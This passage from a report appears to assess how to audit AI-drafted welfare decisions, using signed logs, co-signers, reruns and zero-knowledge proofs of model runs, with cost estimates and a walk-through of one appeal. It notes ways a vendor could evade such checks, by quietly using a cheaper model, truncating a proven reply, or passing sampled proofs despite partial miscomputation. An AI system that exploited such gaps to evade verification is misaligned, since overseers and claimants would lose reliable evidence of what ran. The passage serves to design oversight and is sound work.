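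Rehashing is possible only while someone still has the file. If the agency has erased its copy under data protection law, the worker's own copy may be the last one. The worker could have a new hash of it timestamped without showing the contents to anyone, but few people would know that a stored letter needs this. A union or a public archive could remind workers and get the new timestamp for them.

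## What would it take to deploy this at scale, and what would it cost?

Few people will have an old letter timestamped again, and even fewer could check a cryptographic proof on their own. For these tools to help 2 million claimants a year, organisations have to do most of this work for them, and somebody has to pay those organisations.

### The parts and who could run them

| Part | What it does | Who could run it |
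|---|---|---|
| Model register | Lists the commitment to each approved model, its audit report, permitted uses and dates | A regulator |
| Signing keys | Sign records, receipts and roots | The agency, in devices that never release the keys |
| Log | Holds a commitment to every decision record | The agency, or a service that many agencies share |
| Co-signers | Confirm that everyone sees the same log | The court service, an ombudsman, a claimants' union, a university |
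| Proving and rerunning | Produces evidence of which model ran | The vendor for proofs, an independent data centre for reruns |
| Verification software | Checks signatures, log entries and proofs | Two separate teams, both publishing their code |
| Checking body | Runs the checks for people who cannot | An ombudsman or the tribunal service |

Some of the software already exists. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve's two verifiers are free to use under an open-source licence. The register would be new, although the EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems could serve as one if providers had to enter a commitment along with the description. Razzaq lists enforcing approved models among the uses Anthropic proposes for FlashProve. To do this, a regulator needs a public list to compare the proofs with.

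How anyone checks an entry in the register depends on the proof system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival to FlashProve from the company MoonMath.ai. Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root, so anyone who downloads an open model can recompute it. FlashProve's commitment also hides the weights, so an auditor with access to them has to confirm the entry. According to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment covers at most 688,127 batches. That is about 16 million requests if the vendor proves 24 at a time, but a vendor that proved each claim separately would reach the limit in four months. The register would then need several commitments for one model, and the auditor would have to confirm that they all contain the same weights.

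The system's parts protect claimants only if different organisations run them. If the agency picks its own co-signers, or the vendor picks and pays its own auditor, the claimant must again trust the agency or the vendor. The regulator could assign the auditor and bill the vendor.

### One refusal, from approval to appeal

Suppose all this exists when the warehouse worker applies.

1. In January, the vendor submits its model. An auditor tests the exact version that will answer claims, including any lookup tables, and recomputes the commitment. The regulator adds it to the register, with a hash of the agency's standing instructions.
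2. In March, the claim arrives. The hospital has signed its report. The agency's software gives the case a serial number, assembles the prompt and logs a commitment to it before sending it to the vendor.
3. The vendor runs the model on trusted hardware in an independent data centre, and returns the proposal with an attestation.
4. The official approves the refusal and signs it with a personal key. The record now contains the times at which the official opened the file and signed.
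5. The letter goes out with a signed receipt and a full copy of the record. That evening the co-signers sign the day's root.
6. In April, the worker appeals by ticking a box on a form. The tribunal sends the serial number to the checking body.
7. The checking body confirms that the log contains the record and that the model was on the register that day. The file is too long for a FlashProve proof, so the data centre reruns the case with a stored copy of the model, and the proposal matches.
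8. The checking body then compares the hospital's signature with the file the model read. The signature fails, because the scanner dropped page two.

Both sides receive a one-page statement of these results, and the tribunal asks the hospital for the missing page. In this example, the log and the rerun rule out several explanations, but checking an ordinary signature reveals the mistake. The worker does not need to install anything or know what a hash is.

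Step 7 fails if the vendor has deleted the model, so the agency's contract should require the vendor to leave a copy with the data centre for as long as appeals are possible.

### Which tools for which tier?

| Tier | Every decision | Random sample | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Signed copy; entry in a co-signed log | None needed | Anyone applies the published rule |
| Moderate | The same | Reruns by an auditor | Rerun |
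| High | The same, plus trusted hardware in an independent data centre | Reruns by an auditor | Full proof if the file fits, otherwise a rerun |

A full proof made after a complaint can be as strong as one made on the day of the decision, but only if the agency logged its commitments to the prompt and the reply at the time and the vendor kept the model. The vendor doesn't know who will complain, so cheating on any claim is risky. But it might guess that people without a lawyer rarely appeal, so the random sample has to be drawn from everyone's claims.

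The choice between reruns and proofs may change. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI, treats the two as alternative approaches. One speaker, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois, described how researchers had narrowed the gap in speed over two years, which makes real-time proofs for the largest models more plausible in the coming years.

### The bill at FlashProve's speed

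FlashProve proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100 chip. For 2 million decisions:

2,000,000 / 24 × 223 seconds ≈ 18.6 million seconds ≈ 5,200 hours

One chip could do it in about seven months. Rental prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated this October, lists $5.97 for prepaid capacity at Amazon. At these prices, the agency would pay about $14,000, $18,000 or $31,000 a year, or between 0.7 and 1.5 cents per decision.

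GPU rental prices also change quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that H100 rents rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in one month because companies that could not get newer chips were renting old ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100 rent rose again over a week in late November. Even if rents doubled, the agency would spend less on them than on one engineer's salary.

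Reading 2 million short prompts without proofs costs about $200 in chip time. This method takes at least 70 times as much chip time as ordinary use, but even 70 times that is only about $14,000.

Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, so a year's worth takes up 37.6 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about $10,400 a year. An agency that keeps every proof for ten years will eventually hold 376 terabytes and pay $104,000 a year, several times what it spends on making new ones. It could use slower archive storage for a small fraction of that price, or prove only the disputed cases. If 2% of decisions were disputed, proving those 40,000 would take about 100 hours and cost under $300.

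Staff would cost far more than chips. A team of ten engineers, auditors and support workers at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or 75 cents per decision.

### Files of 50,000 tokens

The calculation so far assumes that the instructions, the file and the reply total about 770 words. A disability file with years of medical reports could run to 50,000 tokens, about 49 times that length. Multiplying FlashProve's bill by 49 gives roughly $700,000 to $1.5 million, but that is too low because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the work of making these comparisons grows with the square of the length.

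Solberg measured longer requests, using the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on a single Nvidia workstation-class chip at $2.50 an hour. A proof took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 397.5 seconds for 16,384. Four requests of 4,096 tokens in one proof took 253.1 seconds. These three timings are enough for a rough formula with a fixed part, a part that grows with the length and a part that grows with its square:

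time ≈ 39 + 41.5n + 12n² seconds

where n is the length in units of 4,096 tokens. For 50,000 tokens, n is 12.2 and the time is about 39 minutes, which costs $1.62. The formula fits the three timings exactly because it has three unknowns, so they cannot show whether it holds for longer files.

| Length of each request | System | Chip-hours a year | Chip cost a year | Proofs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
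| 1,024 tokens | FlashProve | 5,200 | $14,000 to $31,000 | 38 TB |
| 4,096 tokens | Sable | 51,000 | $128,000 | 283 TB |
| 16,384 tokens | Sable | 221,000 | $552,000 | 725 TB |
| 50,000 tokens | Estimated from Sable | 1.3 million | $3.2 million | Over 725 TB |

Nobody could run the last row today. When Solberg tried a request of about 32,000 tokens, the chip ran out of memory.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, which is another drawback for a vendor with a secret model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights. The benefits agency would reach that number in two and a half working days, so for now Sable suits open models.

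Answering claims with an integer version of the model would also reduce accuracy, which is less visible than the spending. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in ordinary text, and it scored 81.8% on a broad exam, compared with 83.2% for the original. Exam questions are a poor guide to disability claims, but if the share of correct proposals fell by the same 1.4 percentage points, the agency would have 28,000 more wrong proposals a year, which would matter far more than the money spent on chips.

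### Long answers

A long answer adds about as much to the cost of a proof as a long file does. Proofs become expensive when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies. Adding 12,288 tokens of reasoning to a 4,096-token file brings the request to 16,384 tokens and raises the cost of a Sable proof from 6.4 cents to 28 cents.

The tribunal also has to know what a proof of the answer covers. Solberg, who has an interest in the comparison, writes that FlashProve's option for checking a whole reply applies a looser test than checking that each token had the highest score. A reply that someone cut short also passes, as if it were a complete but shorter reply. If the model wrote "can do seated work for six hours, but only with frequent breaks", the vendor could cut the reply off at the comma and still have a valid proof. The agency can prevent this by instructing the model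 to end every reply with a fixed closing line and rejecting any reply without it.

### Models behind a vendor's interface

An agency that uses a model through a commercial service cannot produce a proof itself, so the vendor has to supply the evidence and can set the price. The agency learns little by repeating a request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that these services give varying answers even at the setting that should always pick the highest-scoring token.

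*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a design for this situation. Despite its name, the paper is by an independent researcher. The vendor commits to the model it actually uses, including hidden instructions, and keeps serving it in decimal arithmetic. Software records intermediate results while the model runs. Afterwards, the vendor proves that a random sample of the calculation was correct within rounding error. This avoids the accuracy loss of a separate integer version and covers hidden reasoning without revealing it.

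But the guarantee is much weaker. At the default settings, a vendor could do just under half the calculation wrongly, or replace just under half the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song also excludes the case where a vendor does all the work and then changes a few tokens. This guarantee may be acceptable to a customer who fears paying for an expensive model and getting a cheap one, but it doesn't help a claimant whose result depends on one word, "grant" or "refuse".

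There is little evidence on cost. The main complete proof took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At that rate, 2 million decisions would take 250,000 chip-hours. Song has not yet completed the argument that this faster version is zero-knowledge. An agency that needs strong evidence for its high-tier decisions should therefore choose a model that it or an independent data centre can hold a copy of, even if a closed model scores slightly better.

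### Which standards exist?

If every vendor used its own format for records and attestations, the checking body would need separate software for each. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has two working groups whose results would help.

One group is working on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In its design, someone signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, a tamper-evident log with published rules for admission. The service checks the statement against those rules and returns a receipt containing proof that the statement is in the log. The group designed this mainly for software, so that customers can check where a program came from. A register of approved models would be a close fit, since a model is a kind of software. The same design could also handle decision records, because it works for statements on any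 subject, but someone would have to define what those records contain.

The other group works on Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) and published its architecture in 2023 as RFC 9334. The architecture separates the machine that supplies evidence about itself, the verifier that evaluates the evidence, and the party that relies on the result. In the benefits case, these would be the vendor's server, the checking body and the tribunal. The judge would receive a result in a standard form and never have to read an attestation. This does not solve the problem of the vendor's physical access to the server.

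*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes combining these standards for automated decisions. It is an individual draft from July 2026 that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires on 22 January 2027. It defines no protocol or record format, and its stated purpose is to start a discussion about whether such work is needed. The only profile with its own draft covers algorithmic trading, and public administration is listed as a possible future profile.

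The draft also wrongly lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, and it gives the old starting date of August 2026. It claims that auditors could prove they have received every record, but that proof would not cover decisions the agency never logged. Kamimura argues convincingly that hospitals, banks and public agencies will develop incompatible systems without a common standard. For now, an agency could require SCITT receipts and RATS results in its contracts, but it would have to write its own definition of a decision record.

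### Estonia's registries and age checks on phones

Estonia shows that a state can routinely keep tamper-evident records. It has protected state registries with KSI, a system from the company Guardtime, since 2012, and later added health records. Registries send hashes of their data to KSI, which combines them into a new hash tree every second. Guardtime regularly prints a summary value in newspapers, so people can check old records even if the company closes.

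Estonian agencies exchange data through X-Road, a network that signs and timestamps messages and carries more than a billion requests a year for a country of about 1.3 million people. For many of their records, Estonians can also see online which officials and doctors have viewed them. They don't need to understand any mathematics to do this. The data protection authority has penalised people for looking up others without good reason. The benefits agency could similarly show claimants when the model ran on their claim and when an official opened the file.

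Estonia has also had to replace its cryptography quickly. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of its identity cards, and the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards. Many people could renew theirs online. An agency planning for its cryptographic methods to fail would need a similar procedure for replacing its own keys.

Zero-knowledge proofs have reached the public through digital wallets. In 2025 Google introduced age checks in which a phone proves that its owner is over a certain age without revealing a name or birth date. The dating app Bumble was among the first partners. The Google researchers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat designed the method to work with the signatures that identity documents already carry, so the issuing authorities don't have to change anything. Users only have to press a button, and Frigo and shelat reported proving times of about 1.2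 seconds on a phone.

Neither precedent involves proving that an AI model ran correctly. Estonia's logs protect whatever officials enter, and an age check covers one signature and one comparison. The precedents are therefore much better evidence for deploying the log and the signed inputs, the cheap parts of the system, than for deploying the expensive proof of the model's run.

### Who would pay, and who would resist?

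Agencies have little reason to adopt checkable records voluntarily. Claimants and courts would get most of the benefit, while the agency would pay for the records and mainly become more likely to lose cases it should lose. A complete log would also give lawyers a list of everyone affected by an unlawful rule, which in Robodebt was 433,000 people. An honest agency could use the records to quickly refute false claims that it had altered a file, but that is unlikely to persuade an agency that seldom faces such claims.

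Vendors have other reasons to object. They would have to disclose a model's architecture, keep old versions for years, and wait for an audit before each update. Officials may also object, because managers could use the record of when each official opened a file and signed to measure how fast they work. The law could restrict the use of those times to audits and appeals.

The fairest way to fund the register and the checking body would be for the operator to pay the regulator a fee per decision. Charging claimants for checks would deter the people who need them most. Small agencies would need a shared service. A town that decides 5,000 housing claims a year and hired the ten staff itself would pay $300 per decision. A national service covering 20 million decisions a year with the same staff would pay 7.5 cents per decision, though it would probably need more people. The shared service could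 also fill FlashProve's batches of 24 requests, which a small agency may not receive in a day. Proving one request at a time is about six times slower per request.

The checks could tie an agency to its vendor. Each proof system works only with the model designs its developers have adapted it to, and Song points out that trusted hardware limits the choice of chips. After paying for an audit, a register entry and years of stored evidence, an agency may be reluctant to switch vendors. It can reduce this dependence by owning its records, using published formats and keeping verification software that works without the vendor. Estonia relies on one company for KSI, but public libraries hold the newspapers in which KSI's hashes are published.

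### Would caseworkers be a better use of the money?

For short files, the proofs cost too little for this to matter. At $50 an hour, the $31,000 would pay for about 620 hours of a caseworker's time, or about a third of a working year.

For 50,000-token files, the objection is convincing. The $3.2 million would pay experienced caseworkers to spend an hour on each of about 65,000 refusals. If 10% of these refusals are wrong and the caseworkers notice half of the errors, the agency would correct 3,250 of them. If the vendor secretly uses a cheaper model for 0.1% of decisions, and this changes the outcome in one in 20 of those cases, proofs for everyone would protect 100 people. These rates are invented, but the vendor's cheating would have to be far more common for the proofs to help as many people.

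The low cost of reruns further strengthens the case against proving every decision. At 16,384 tokens, a Sable proof takes 41 times as long as computing the answer. If the ratio is similar for longer files, one rerun costs about 4 cents, and the 4,603 random checks that would almost certainly expose such a vendor cost less than $200 in chip time. Rerunning all 2 million decisions would cost about $80,000, so nearly all of the $3.2 million for universal proofs would pay for not having to trust the auditor.

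An ordinary audit is also good value. If experienced staff reread 1,000 randomly chosen refusals at an hour each, the agency would pay $50,000 and learn the share of wrong refusals to within about 2 percentage points. No log or proof can provide that number. An agency with a limited budget should therefore pay for this audit, the co-signed log and the random reruns before any full proofs.

An agency should not drop the log to hire more caseworkers. A caseworker who rereads a file sees only its current contents and cannot tell whether somebody changed it earlier. Fujitsu, for example, was able to change accounts in Horizon.
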